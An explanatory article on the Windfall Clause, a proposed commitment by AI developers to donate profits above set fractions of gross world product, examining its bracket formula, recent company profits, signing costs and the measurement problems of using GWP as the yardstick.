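# Gross world product as the measure of windfall profits in the Windfall Clause

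## What the Windfall Clause is and why it compares profit with world output

The Windfall Clause is a proposed contract in which a company that develops artificial intelligence (AI) promises, years in advance, to donate part of its profits if they ever become extraordinarily large. Six researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford, developed the proposal. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, first outlined it in a short conference paper. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, wrote a full report on the design of the promise, its standing in company law, and the objections to it.

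Firms sign the Windfall Clause voluntarily, but the promise is meant to bind them like any other contract, so outsiders must be able to tell when a firm's profit is large enough to trigger payment. The clause therefore compares the firm's annual profit with the output of the whole world economy. At ordinary profit levels, the firm owes nothing. It owes a little as its profit approaches 1% of world output, and a substantial share of every further dollar past 1%. World output in 2018 was about $86 trillion, so the 1% mark was roughly $860 billion of profit in a single year.

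The proposal starts from the view, held by some economists, that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internal combustion engine, one that changes nearly every industry. If AI systems became able to do most paid work, employers could replace workers with them, and income would shift from wages to the owners of the systems. Those owners might be few. A handful of firms already tend to dominate digital industries, partly because serving one more customer costs so little. An AI system that could apply what it learned in one field to another would give a further advantage to firms with data from many fields. The shareholders of a few companies could then collect much of the gain while large numbers of people lost their livelihoods.

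O'Keefe and colleagues call a windfall "unlikely, but not implausible", and acknowledge that economists disagree about whether automation will cause lasting unemployment and how concentrated the AI industry will become. The clause costs a signatory little or nothing if the windfall never arrives, which is much of its appeal to a board of directors. Any windfall money would by default go to people around the world, not mainly to citizens of the country that taxes the firm, so world output is a more suitable measure than any single country's output.

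### The quantities in the comparison

Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the value of all the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. Counting only final goods and services prevents double counting. For example, GDP includes the loaf that a shopper buys but not the flour that the baker bought, because the price of the loaf already covers the flour. Gross world product, or GWP, is the sum of every country's GDP. Statisticians must convert these GDPs to a common currency before adding them, either at market exchange rates or at purchasing power parity (rates that adjust for price differences between countries), and the two methods give different totals.

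Profit is what a firm has left from its sales after paying its costs, and O'Keefe and colleagues measure it before income tax. It is usually far smaller than sales. A firm that keeps 20 cents of each dollar of sales would need sales equal to 5% of GWP to make a profit equal to 1%. Profit also excludes wages, although they reflect part of what the firm contributes to world output. A company whose profit equals 1% of GWP therefore accounts for considerably more than 1% of the world economy.

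A marginal rate applies only to the part of a firm's profit that falls within a given bracket, as in an income tax. If the rate is zero on the first $100 of profit and 20% on anything above that, a firm with a profit of $150 owes $10, which is 20% of the last $50.

### Two meanings of "windfall"

The 2019 paper defines a windfall as profits that a firm could not earn without "fundamental, economically transformative breakthroughs in AI capabilities". The 2020 report defines it as extremely high annual profits, with 1% of GWP or more as the indicative threshold. In a 2019 talk, Cullen O'Keefe, the lead author of both, presented the breakthrough as the qualitative definition and profits on the order of trillions of dollars a year, or above 1% of world GDP, as the quantitative one.

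The clause is aimed at profits from a fundamental breakthrough in AI, and it uses profit as a percentage of gross world product (GWP) as a proxy for that breakthrough. A contract based on the breakthrough itself would be hard to apply, because somebody would have to decide whether a given advance was fundamental and how much of a large company's profit came from it rather than from selling phones or advertising. Hundreds of billions of dollars would depend on the answer. Accountants and statisticians already produce figures for profit and GWP, so using their ratio leaves much less to dispute. The formula in the 2020 report therefore counts all of a firm's consolidated profit, which includes the profit of the parent company and its subsidiaries, whether or not AI produced it.

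A profit of 1% of GWP is an imperfect sign of a transformative AI breakthrough. O'Keefe and colleagues found no firm in history whose profit would have reached that level, so a company that reached it would be doing something new, but not necessarily with AI. A transformative breakthrough could also leave every firm below the threshold, for instance if competition lowered prices so that customers received most of the gain. The 1% figure is also imprecise. In 2018 it was less than a trillion dollars, while a profit in the "trillions" would have been more than 2% of GWP.

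### Bostrom's trillion-dollar ceiling

The name and the basic idea appeared earlier, in *Superintelligence* (2014) by Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute. Bostrom argued for a "common good principle", under which people should develop machine intelligence that surpasses their own only for the benefit of all humanity. He thought commercial firms could honour the principle by adopting a "windfall clause". Profits up to a very high ceiling, "say, a trillion dollars annually", would go to shareholders as usual, and everything above it would go to humanity at large. A firm would give up almost nothing by agreeing, because it was so unlikely to earn that much.

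In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* (2020), O'Keefe confirmed that the phrase comes from Bostrom's book. People at the institute had liked the idea but not pursued it, because they were unsure whether company directors could legally promise to give away shareholders' money. O'Keefe took up that question as an intern in the summer of 2018, and the larger project grew out of it.

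Bostrom's earlier clause takes every dollar above the ceiling, a marginal rate of 100%, while the highest rate in the 2020 formula is 50%. Bostrom also set the ceiling for firms as an absolute sum, whereas O'Keefe and colleagues use a share of world output.

Bostrom did propose a relative measure, but for states. Countries could agree that if any one country's GDP ever exceeded a very high fraction of world GDP (he suggested 90%), the excess would be shared evenly among everyone. The comparison is obvious for a state, since its GDP is part of the world total. Comparing a firm's profit with world output is less natural, and O'Keefe admitted in the interview that it was a "slightly weird measurement", but explained that the size of the profit matters less than its size relative to the global economy.

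For a firm signing in 2018, the choice between the two kinds of threshold would have made little immediate difference. A trillion dollars was then about 1.2% of GWP. The gap between the two thresholds widens as the economy grows.

### Why a fixed sum would go out of date

The argument for a relative threshold starts from the fact that a signatory may have to pay decades after it signs. O'Keefe and colleagues intend this delay, because firms will agree most readily while none of them has a serious prospect of a windfall and the expected cost is very low. Their worked example places the windfall in 2060, close to the median date by which AI researchers in an earlier survey expected machines to outperform people at all economically relevant tasks.

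Long agreements tend to go wrong when conditions change. *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times* (O'Keefe, 2019), a study of contracts that people might make before advanced AI arrives, gives an example from a 1944 California court case. A customer had rented neon signs for a long term, and then wartime restrictions on night lighting made the signs useless. If the customer had foreseen the restrictions, the contract would surely have been different. Advanced AI makes this problem worse because the parties may be unable to list the possible outcomes, let alone say which are likely.

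O'Keefe proposes leaving some decisions until later, when people will know more, but fixing in advance the standard for making them. A threshold set as a share of GWP works in much the same way. The parties agree on the percentage when they sign. A designated body such as the World Bank later estimates GWP for the year the payment is due, and that estimate determines the threshold in dollars.

World output rises over a few decades in any case, and AI may make it rise unusually fast. The argument does not depend on a forecast of the growth rate. The clause is meant for unlikely futures in which AI creates dramatic economic value, and in those futures the world economy could well have grown so much that any fixed sum would be small in comparison. A fixed threshold would therefore be least reliable in the cases the clause is meant for.

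If the contract set a threshold of $1 trillion in 2018 and raised it only with inflation, the threshold would shrink as a share of GWP, because the adjustment would account for rising prices but not for growth in world output. If the world economy grew by 3% a year in real terms, the threshold would fall from 1.2% of GWP to about 0.36% after forty years. At 10% annual growth, it would fall below 0.03%, less than half the share of GWP that Apple's profit represented in 2018. A profit of $1 trillion in 2018 prices, extraordinary when the firm signed, would by then be quite ordinary for a large company.

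The threshold should therefore move with the economy. O'Keefe and colleagues call this property scale-sensitivity in the 2020 report. In the 2019 paper they called it elasticity and justified it as keeping the focus on "relative windfall, not nominal profits". A threshold set as a share of GWP stays the same relative to the economy however fast the economy grows, and it would fall in absolute terms if world output shrank.

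*The Windfall Clause* also mostly takes for granted that whether a profit is a windfall depends on its size relative to the world economy. This seems right for worries about concentrated wealth and political power, since a firm's hold over an economy depends on how much of that economy it commands. It is less obvious for the worry about people who have lost their jobs, because their needs do not shrink when GWP rises. This leaves room for objections to a threshold that moves with GWP.

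### What the formula has to do

O'Keefe and colleagues give the name Windfall Function to the rule that turns a firm's profit into the amount it owes. They want the function to meet six requirements:

- Transparency: outsiders can easily work out what a signatory owes and whether it has paid.
- Scale-sensitivity: the amount depends on the size of the world economy when the payment falls due.
- Adequacy: the money is in proportion to the problems that the clause should ease.
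- Pre-windfall commitment: a signatory pays small sums as it nears windfall profits, which tests the arrangements and gives evidence that it meant its promise.
- Incentive alignment: a firm always does better by earning more.
- Competitiveness: signing does not put a firm at a serious disadvantage against rivals that have not signed.

The formula uses GWP for scale-sensitivity. GWP also makes the formula transparent, because anyone can look up a published estimate and do the division. *The Windfall Clause* concedes that people could dispute the true value of GWP, and proposes that the contract name an unbiased expert body to determine it. A fixed dollar threshold would be slightly more transparent, since nobody would have to estimate anything, but a threshold based on GWP keeps its meaning over time.

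Adequacy, pre-windfall commitment and incentive alignment depend on the rates and the profit levels at which they begin. Badly chosen rates would fail all three, whether or not the formula used GWP. Competitiveness also depends mostly on the rates, but using GWP makes some difference. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that tying payments to GWP ensures that only very successful firms owe much. A fixed threshold would gradually come to include moderately successful firms as the economy grew.

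*The Windfall Clause* offers its function as an illustration, a "proof of concept" for others to build on that "should not be taken as a firm proposal". O'Keefe told the Future of Life Institute that he expected the eventual function to look different, and he leaned towards a trigger based on a firm's market capitalisation (the total value of its shares), which managers have less incentive to understate than profit. Market capitalisation would then replace profit in the comparison, but the case for measuring against world output would remain, because a fixed threshold for market value would go out of date in a growing economy just as one for profit does.

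## How the obligation is calculated and which firms reach the brackets

O'Keefe and colleagues divide a firm's profit for the year by GWP for the same year and call the result the firm's proportional profits. They then apply marginal rates that rise over four brackets. In the table below, P is the firm's profit and G is GWP. The formulas in the last column follow from the rates.

| Profit as a share of GWP | Marginal rate | Total owed |
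|---|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% | 0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | 0.01P − 0.00001G |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | 0.2P − 0.00191G |
| Above 10% | 50% | 0.5P − 0.03191G |

The formula for the 20% bracket adds up what a firm owes on three slices of its profit (P). The firm owes nothing on the slice up to 0.1% of GWP (G). It owes 1% on the slice from 0.1% to 1% of GWP, or 0.00009G, and 20% on everything above that, or 0.2 × (P − 0.01G). The total is 0.2P − 0.00191G.

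In the first example in the 2020 report, a firm's profit equals 2% of GWP. The firm owes 0.009% of GWP on the profit charged at the 1% rate and 0.2% of GWP on the profit charged at the 20% rate. The total is 0.209% of GWP, about a tenth of its profit.

In the second example, a firm earns $5 trillion in 2060. O'Keefe and colleagues chose that figure for convenience, not as a forecast. They use an OECD projection of $268 trillion for GWP that year, and both figures are in 2010 dollars. The firm owes nothing on its first $268 billion, $24.12 billion on the next $2.412 trillion, and $464 billion on the remaining $2.32 trillion. The total is $488.12 billion, which is more than Americans gave to charity in 2018.

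O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that GWP could be higher if the OECD projection leaves out the effects of advanced AI, and the amount owed depends heavily on GWP. If AI had doubled GWP to $536 trillion, the same $5 trillion in profit would be just under 1% of GWP, and the firm would owe about $45 billion.

### Why the total does not jump

The marginal rate rises from 1% to 20% when profit passes 1% of GWP, but the higher rate applies only to profit above that threshold. If GWP is $100 trillion, the threshold is $1 trillion. A firm that earns exactly $1 trillion owes $9 billion, and one more dollar of profit adds 20 cents.

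Because the rates are marginal, a firm always keeps most of each additional dollar. The share of its total profit that it owes rises gradually, from 0.9% when profit reaches 1% of GWP to about 18% when profit reaches 10%. If the 20% rate applied to the whole profit, the obligation would jump from $9 billion to $200 billion at the 1% mark. A firm that passed the mark would then keep less than if it had stopped there, until its profit reached about $1.24 trillion.

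O'Keefe and colleagues chose rates that would be familiar to companies. The 1% rate is about the share of pre-tax profit that a typical Fortune 500 company already gives away. The 20% rate is slightly below the American corporate tax rate of 21%, so the clause works like a second tax on windfall profits. O'Keefe and colleagues find it hard to imagine any firm reaching the 50% rate. Even a firm that kept 20 cents of every dollar of sales as profit would need sales equal to half of GWP.

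### What counts as profit, and how a firm might shrink it

P is the firm's consolidated income before income taxes, so a high tax bill does not reduce what a signatory owes under the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues left out any adjustment for tax because it would be legally and economically complex, though they think one might be necessary.

The formula also treats each year separately, so a firm that loses money for a decade and then earns a windfall gets no credit for the losses. Because the rates rise with profit, a firm can owe less by spreading a windfall over several years. A firm that earns 2% of GWP in one year and nothing in the next owes 0.209% of GWP. If it earned the same profit evenly over the two years, it would owe 0.018%, less than a tenth as much. Accounting rules limit how far a company can shift income between years, but they leave some room.

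O'Keefe and colleagues expect firms to look for ways out, since trillions of dollars could be at stake. The simplest would be to book profits in an affiliate that never signed the clause. They reply that the contract can bind the parent company and count the profits of all its subsidiaries worldwide. American multinationals have been able to defer tax by keeping earnings abroad, but the clause can count those earnings while they are still abroad. A court might also treat shifting profits this way as a fraud on creditors or a breach of the duty to perform a contract in good faith.

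These replies work well while one company controls the others, but less well for a spin-off in which shareholders receive shares in a separate company that the parent no longer controls. Two independent firms with profits of 1% of GWP each would together owe far less than one firm with 2%, so the contract would have to bind successor companies too.

A firm cannot avoid its obligation by paying dividends, because they come out of profit that the formula has already counted. American law also requires a company to allow for its liabilities before it pays dividends.

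A signatory might instead sell its AI systems to a firm that has not signed. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that this would be a bad bargain. The sale price counts towards the seller's profit, so the seller owes a share of the proceeds under the clause, just as it would have owed a share of the later earnings. Shareholders would gain only if the buyer paid more than the systems were worth to the seller.

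That argument assumes that the clause takes as large a share of the sale price as it would of the later profits. This might not hold for an early sale. Suppose GWP is $100 trillion and a system has a one-in-ten chance of being worth $10 trillion. A buyer might pay $1 trillion for it, and the seller would owe only $9 billion on the sale. If the system then succeeded, the buyer would owe nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues do not claim to have closed every such loophole.

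Reinvestment is a harder problem, because much of it is desirable. In a note to its definition of profit, the Windfall Clause paper says that signatories' accounting methods need further discussion, especially so that firms can "prudently reinvest profits without the Clause punishing them for doing so". Elsewhere it raises the opposite concern, that a firm might make unnecessary capital expenditures to keep its profit low.

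Under ordinary accounting, a company that reinvests its earnings generally deducts research spending from profit at once but spreads the cost of a data centre over the years it expects to use it. Apple reported a pre-tax profit of $132.7 billion in its fiscal 2025 accounts, released through Business Wire, after deducting $34.6 billion for research and development. Another $25 billion of research would have cut that profit to under $108 billion, below 0.1% of GWP.

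No firm would spend a dollar on research to save one cent in donations, but in the 20% bracket each extra dollar of research would reduce the donation by 20 cents. An AI company with a windfall could pay for a fifth of its additional research with money that would otherwise have gone to the public. The 2020 report leaves open whether the clause should allow this, which depends on the clause's purpose as much as its accounting.

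### The most profitable firms, in 2018 and now

O'Keefe and colleagues compared the brackets with the profits of the most profitable firms of 2018. GWP was $85.791 trillion, so the 0.1% mark was about $86 billion. Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, made about $111 billion, or 0.129% of GWP. Apple came second with $59.5 billion, which they give as approximately 0.06% of GWP, although it is closer to 0.07%.

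*The Windfall Clause* describes Aramco as the only existing firm to reach the 1% bracket, but states on the next page that no firm is yet profitable enough to owe anything. Under the paper's formula, Aramco would have owed about $252 million.

Both profit figures are also after tax, although the same report defines profit before tax. Apple's pre-tax profit in fiscal 2018 was $72.9 billion, or 0.085% of GWP, so it would still have owed nothing. The correction matters more for Aramco, which pays close to half its profit in tax. Its pre-tax profit was about $213 billion, or 0.25% of GWP, and it would have owed roughly $1.3 billion.

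World output at market exchange rates is now around $120 trillion a year, which puts the 0.1% threshold at $120 billion and the 1% threshold at $1.2 trillion. An error of $1 trillion in GWP would change the bill of a firm in the bracket with the 1% rate by only $10 million, but it could determine whether a firm near the lower threshold owed anything.

Apple's annual profit has passed 0.1% of gross world product. Apple (2026) reported record sales of $479 billion for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. Apple's *Q3 2026 Form 10-Q* (2026) reports a pre-tax profit of $123.1 billion for the first nine months, and Xinhua's *Apple reports revenue, net income growth in Q4* (2026) reports operating income of $35.6 billion for the final quarter. Operating income leaves out interest and investment gains, but these are small at Apple, so adding the two figures gives a pre-tax profit of about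 $159 billion for the year.

NVIDIA, which designs chips for AI, has grown much faster. Its pre-tax profit was $141.5 billion in the year to January 2026, up from $33.8 billion two years earlier, according to *NVIDIA Corporation — Consolidated Financial Statements*. Data centres brought in $197 billion of its $216 billion in sales that year, as Fortune (2026) reported, so most of its business now depends on demand for AI.

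NVIDIA's operating income has been higher still in more recent quarters. The company reported $77.5 billion for the three months to October 2026 and $63.7 billion for the three months before that. For the two preceding quarters it reported $53.8 billion and $44.5 billion, on a slightly different accounting basis. The four quarters add up to about $239 billion.

| Firm and period | Profit | Share of GWP | Amount owed | Growth needed to reach 1% |
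|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, year to September 2026 | about $159 billion | 0.13% | about $390 million | 7.5 times |
| NVIDIA, year to January 2026 | $141.5 billion | 0.12% | about $215 million | 8.5 times |
| NVIDIA, four quarters to October 2026 (operating income) | about $239 billion | 0.20% | about $1.2 billion | 5 times |

Other firms have also passed 0.1% of GWP. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made about $132 billion in 2025 even after tax. Microsoft's pre-tax profit of about $124 billion in the year to June 2025 was just over 0.1% of GWP at the time. Aramco's pre-tax profit was roughly $200 billion in 2024, less than a fifth of the amount needed to reach 1%.

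NVIDIA looks like the firm most likely to reach 1% of GWP. Its operating income in the latest quarter was 115% higher than a year earlier, and four quarters at that level would total $310 billion. Two more years of growth at that rate would take it past 1%, though growth that fast rarely lasts.

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is far below the lowest threshold because it still runs at a loss. If all these firms had signed, a phone maker and a chip designer would now be paying small sums, while OpenAI, one of the best-known AI developers, would be paying nothing.

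### What signing costs in advance

The expected cost of signing is the size of the later payments multiplied by the chance of owing them, discounted because they would come far in the future. O'Keefe and colleagues estimated this cost in their 2019 paper and repeated the estimate in 2020.

"The Windfall Clause: Distributing the Benefits of AI for the Common Good" considers a firm that in 2019 has a 1% chance of reaching the $5 trillion profit of the earlier example. If it succeeds, it owes $488.12 billion every year from 2060 onwards. Discounted at 10% a year, roughly what internet software firms pay for capital, those payments have a present value of $64.9 billion. Because the firm has only a 1% chance of owing them, its expected cost is $649 million. For comparison, the largest corporate donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead Sciences, gave $414 million in cash. All these sums are in 2010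 dollars.

The estimate contains a slip. The standard way to discount at 10% is to divide a payment by 1.1 for each year of waiting, because a dollar invested at 10% grows to $1.10 in a year. O'Keefe and colleagues multiply by 0.9 instead, which is equivalent to a discount rate of about 11.1%. The gap is small over one year but large over the 41 years from 2019 to 2060. With t as the number of years after 2019, and the sums running from t = 41 without end, the two methods give:

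- Multiplying by 0.9: 1% × Σ ($488.12 billion × 0.9^t) = $649 million
- Dividing by 1.1: 1% × Σ ($488.12 billion ÷ 1.1^t) = $1.08 billion

The corrected cost is 2.6 times Gilead's gift, compared with about 1.6 times for the published cost. This comparison makes the clause look somewhat more expensive than it is, because it sets the total cost of a permanent promise against one year of giving. At a 10% discount rate, $1.08 billion is equivalent to about $108 million a year forever.

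The assumed date affects the expected cost far more than the error does. If a firm signed in 2026 with a 1% chance of owing the same yearly sum from 2040, its expected cost would be about $14 billion.

O'Keefe and colleagues need the cost to be low because the law requires directors to act in their company's interests, and courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, also expect corporate gifts to be reasonable. Delaware judges have used the limit on tax deductions for corporate giving, 10% of taxable income, as a guide. Under the illustrative formula, a signatory owes more than 10% of its pre-tax profit once that profit passes 1.91% of GWP. A court that looked only at the eventual payment might well find it excessive.

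*The Windfall Clause: Distributing the Benefits of AI for the Common Good* argues that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the directors made it. It compares the promise to the stock options that Facebook granted its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in 2005. The options eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax, an absurd reward when set against the company's $100 million valuation earlier in 2005. But they were worth little when Facebook granted them, and the directors' decision should be judged by that value.

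On this view, directors may sign if they can reasonably believe that the benefits, such as goodwill among employees, customers and governments, justify the expected cost. For a company of Apple's size, the difference between $649 million and $1.08 billion is unlikely to change that judgement. Signing is harder to justify for a young AI firm without profits, and harder still for a firm with good prospects. If the chance of a windfall were 10% instead of 1%, the corrected cost would be $10.8 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a firm in that position might promise a smaller share of its future profits.

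## What gross world product measures and how far the figure can move

Bodies such as the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) calculate gross world product (GWP) by converting each country's GDP to dollars and adding the results. The conversion method affects the total more than anything else in the calculation.

The simpler method of converting national output into dollars uses market exchange rates, usually the average for the year. If a dollar buys 80 rupees, an Indian haircut that costs 200 rupees adds $2.50 to GWP, while a similar haircut in an American city might add $25. Purchasing power parity (PPP) corrects for such price differences. Statisticians compare what similar goods and services cost in each country and calculate how many rupees buy what a dollar buys in the United States. Converting India's output at that rate gives a much larger figure than the market rate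 does.

China's output is also much larger at PPP. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), which uses IMF forecasts, puts China's 2026 output at $21.55 trillion at market exchange rates. The IMF's PPP figure is $44.55 trillion, according to the Taiwanese broadcaster SETN (2026).

The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) lists gross world product in 2025 as $118.2 trillion at market exchange rates and $210.3 trillion at PPP. The PPP total was 52% larger than the market total in 2018 and 78% larger in 2025. The gap widened partly because poorer countries, which count for more at PPP, have grown faster.

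The choice of method could decide most of what a signatory owes. Suppose a firm earns $1.5 trillion in a year. If GWP is a round $120 trillion, the profit is above the 1% threshold and the firm owes $70.8 billion. If GWP is $200 trillion, the profit is below the threshold and the firm owes $13 billion. The latest totals give a similar contrast:

| GWP figure | Total | 1% threshold | Owed on $1.5 trillion |
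|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, market rates | $118.2 trillion | $1.18 trillion | $74.3 billion |
| 2026, market rates (April forecast) | $126.3 trillion | $1.26 trillion | $58.8 billion |
| 2026, market rates (October forecast) | about $128 trillion | $1.28 trillion | $55.5 billion |
| 2025, PPP | $210.3 trillion | $2.10 trillion | $12.9 billion |
| 2026, PPP (April forecast) | $222.8 trillion | $2.23 trillion | $12.8 billion |

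The conversion method also matters at today's profit levels. Apple's latest annual profit of about $159 billion is roughly 0.13% of GWP at market rates but only 0.07% at PPP, so Apple would owe nothing if GWP were measured at PPP.

### Which measure the clause uses

O'Keefe and colleagues define GWP as global GDP, without choosing between market exchange rates and PPP. Their comparison with the most profitable firms of 2018 uses the World Bank's series for GDP in current US dollars, a market-rate total. Their example of a firm that earns $5 trillion in 2060 uses an OECD forecast in 2010 dollars. The OECD normally expresses its long-term forecasts at PPP. If it did so here, the paper tests its thresholds against GWP at market rates but illustrates them with GWP at PPP.

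That mismatch would make the payment in the example too small. If the PPP total were still 52% larger than the market total in 2060, the OECD's $268 trillion would be about $176 trillion at market rates. The firm would then owe about $664 billion instead of $488 billion, and the expected cost of signing, which depends on the same payments, would also rise by 36%.

Market exchange rates suit the clause better than purchasing power parity (PPP). A firm's accounts convert its foreign earnings at market rates, so dividing its profit by a PPP total mixes market dollars with PPP dollars. A firm that collected all the world's income in 2025 would have earned only 56% of GWP at PPP. Market rates also reflect a firm's power to buy things abroad, such as chips, companies or land, which is the kind of power that makes a concentrated windfall worrying.

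PPP is the better guide to living standards, because people in poorer countries pay less for rent, haircuts and other things that aren't traded across borders. It would help in judging how far a donation from the windfall might go in a given country, but that is a separate question from whether a firm has earned a windfall.

### Swings in the dollar

The main weakness of a market-rate total is that it moves with the dollar's exchange rate. In 2015 the world economry grew by about 3% in real terms, yet GWP in dollars fell by more than 5%, mainly because the dollar had risen sharply. The dollar had a similar effect in 2022, when, according to the IMF, the PPP total rose by 11% through growth and inflation while the market-rate total rose by only 4.3%.

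A stronger dollar could increase what a signatory owes, as a rough calculation shows. The United States accounts for $32.6 trillion of the $128 trillion gross world product (GWP) forecast for 2026. If the dollar rose by 10% against every other currency, the rest of the world's output would be worth $86.7 trillion instead of $95.4 trillion, and GWP would fall to about $119 trillion. A signatory with a profit of $1.5 trillion would then owe about $72 billion instead of $55.5 billion, although the world was producing as much as before.

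This assumes the firm earns its profit in dollars. If it earned the same mix of currencies as the world economy, its profit would shrink along with GWP and the ratio would stay the same. Many American technology companies charge much of the world in dollars, so their profits would fall less than GWP.

Averaging would reduce these swings. The World Bank uses exchange rates averaged over three years, with an adjustment for inflation, when it sorts countries into income groups. A contract could do the same, though its formula would be slightly more complicated.

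Forecasts of gross world product offer little protection against currency movements, because forecasters rarely try to predict them. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), published in October, assumes that most inflation-adjusted exchange rates will stay at their August 2026 average. The total for the year will depend on actual exchange rates.

### Revisions and delays

National statisticians revise their estimates as tax records, surveys and censuses come in. In October 2025, the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2025) put GWP for 2024 at $111.1 trillion. Six months later, the IMF had raised it to $111.6 trillion. A signatory in the 20% bracket owes $1.91 billion less for each extra trillion dollars of GWP, so this revision would have reduced its bill by about $930 million.

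Larger revisions happen when a country overhauls its methods, but even these usually change GWP little. In 2014 Nigeria's statistics office updated its accounts and found that the economy was 89% larger than it had thought, which added about $240 billion, or 0.3%, to the world total.

PPP totals are more exposed to revision, because a new round of price collection can change the figures for several large countries at once. New price data published in 2007 cut the World Bank's estimate of China's output at PPP by about 40%, which alone lowered the world total by roughly 5%. India's estimate fell by a similar proportion. Actual production had not fallen in either country. The risk of such revisions is another reason to prefer market rates for a contract.

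Forecasts for a year still in progress change more than estimates for a finished one. The IMF's forecast for GWP in 2026 was $123.6 trillion in October 2025, $126.3 trillion in April 2026 and more than $128 trillion in October 2026. Our World in Data's *How fast is the global economy growing* reports that the IMF lowered its forecast of real growth in 2026 to 3.1% during the year. The dollar total still rose because it also depends on prices and exchange rates.

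The clause must also match a firm's financial year to a calendar year. A company whose year ends in January, as NVIDIA's does, reports its profit within weeks, before anyone has a good estimate of GWP for the year just finished. The contract could use the previous year's total to avoid waiting, but the total can change a lot in a year. The firm with a profit of $1.5 trillion would owe $74.3 billion if the contract used GWP for 2025 and $58.8 billion if it used the April forecast for 2026.

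An out-of-date GWP figure would matter more in the sort of future the clause is meant for. If AI made GWP grow by 30% a year, a figure one year out of date would be 23% too low, and so would the threshold. It would be safer to wait for a proper estimate and settle the difference afterwards, since a delay of some months does little harm to a donation of this size.

### What AI may do to the measure

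GDP measures what people pay for goods and services, not how much they benefit from them. A free chatbot that saves someone an afternoon adds almost nothing to GDP, apart from any advertising it carries. When a company buys an AI service and uses it up to make another product, the payment counts only through the price of the final product, just as a baker's flour counts only through the price of the bread.

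The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated the size of this uncounted benefit in 2025. They asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The average answer was $98, or about $97 billion a year across an estimated 82 million users. The main suppliers earned only about $7 billion from such tools in 2024. Answers to such questions are uncertain, and GDP also leaves out this kind of benefit from bread and running water. Still, AI could greatly widen the gap between benefit and measured output.

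This gap matters less for the clause than it might seem, because a company earns no profit from benefits it gives away. Those benefits are therefore missing from both the company's profit and GWP. GWP would be a poor measure of how much life had improved, but still a fair measure of the income that the company's profit came from.

Falling prices make real GWP grow faster than nominal GWP. Nominal GWP values each year's output at that year's prices, while real GWP removes the effect of price changes. If AI doubled the quantity of everything produced and halved every price, real GWP would double but nominal GWP would not change. Central banks usually aim for prices to rise by about 2% a year, so they would probably respond by encouraging more spending, which would raise nominal GWP.

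The clause divides profit in current dollars by GWP in current dollars, so it needs only nominal GWP, which statisticians calculate from the amount people spent. This is an advantage because to calculate real output, they must also judge how much better this year's AI system is than last year's, and they may never agree.

A change in the definition of GDP would be harder to avoid. In March 2025 the United Nations Statistical Commission adopted a new edition of the System of National Accounts, the international standard for measuring GDP. Countries plan to apply it from around 2029 or 2030. The new edition treats data as an asset that firms produce, so a company's spending on collecting and organising data for its own long-term use will count as investment and raise GDP. It also lists AI separately within software, which will make spending on AI easier to see but will not by itself raise GDP.

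An earlier change suggests how large the effect could be. In 2013 the United States began to count research and development as investment and made other revisions to its accounts, which together raised its GDP for 2012 by 3.6%. If the new standard raised GWP by 2%, the firm with a profit of $1.5 trillion would owe about $5 billion less on 2026 figures. Company accounts would not change to match, because accountants still deduct most research spending from profit.

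### Why profit is not a slice of world output

A profit "equal to 1% of GWP" may include gains that are not part of GWP, although most of an ordinary firm's profit is. Economists can calculate GDP by adding up the incomes that production generates, mainly wages and business earnings. Accounting profit can also include gains on assets that a firm merely owns. If its shares in another company rise in value by $100 billion, its reported profit may rise by $100 billion, although nobody has produced anything.

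Berkshire Hathaway, an American conglomerate with a large portfolio of shares, made a pre-tax profit of about $120 billion in 2023, including roughly $75 billion in investment gains. The profit was 0.11% of that year's GWP of $107.2 trillion, so Berkshire would have entered the 1% bracket. Without the investment gains, its profit would have been far below the threshold for that bracket.

The same could happen to AI companies and their backers on a larger scale. Amazon's pre-tax profit for the third quarter of 2025 included a $9.5 billion gain on its stake in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In an investment boom, such gains might push a firm over a threshold before customers had paid much for AI, and a crash could erase the gains the next year. The firm would not get its earlier donation back, because the clause treats each year separately.

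Using operating income instead of total profit would remove most of these gains. It would also let a firm avoid paying on a windfall from selling its stake in a successful AI company, which is the kind of windfall the clause should cover. As a compromise, the clause could count a gain only when the firm sells the asset.

The world's total revenue is larger than GWP because it includes sales between businesses, while GWP counts only the value each business adds. Suppose a farmer sells wheat to a miller for $1, the miller sells flour to a baker for $2, and the baker sells a loaf for $5. Total revenue is $8, but the three businesses have added only $5 to GDP. O'Keefe and colleagues confuse the two measures when they write that a firm with profits above 10% of GWP and a profit margin of 20% would receive at least half of the world's revenue. At the 10% threshold, the firm's revenue would equal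 half of GWP. If the world's total revenue were twice GWP, a plausible ratio, the firm would receive a quarter of it.

*The Windfall Clause* also describes a 20% margin as unusually high. NVIDIA's pre-tax profit margin was about 65% in the year to January 2026. At that margin, a firm would need sales of only about 15% of GWP to reach the 50% bracket. This would still be extraordinary, but much less far-fetched than one company taking half of all the money that businesses receive.

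### What a designated body can settle

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that an expert body such as the World Bank should settle the value of GWP. In support, they cite *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, in which O'Keefe describes expert determination. In this procedure, the two sides agree in advance to accept an expert's decision on a technical question, often the value of a business or property.

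Expert determination is usually cheaper and quicker than going to court, and its results are hard to overturn. British courts, for example, generally intervene only in cases such as fraud, bias or a serious departure from the expert's instructions. A signatory that disliked the World Bank's figure would therefore have little chance of delaying payment by producing a rival estimate. It could still refuse to pay, and the other side would then need a court or an arbitrator to enforce the decision.

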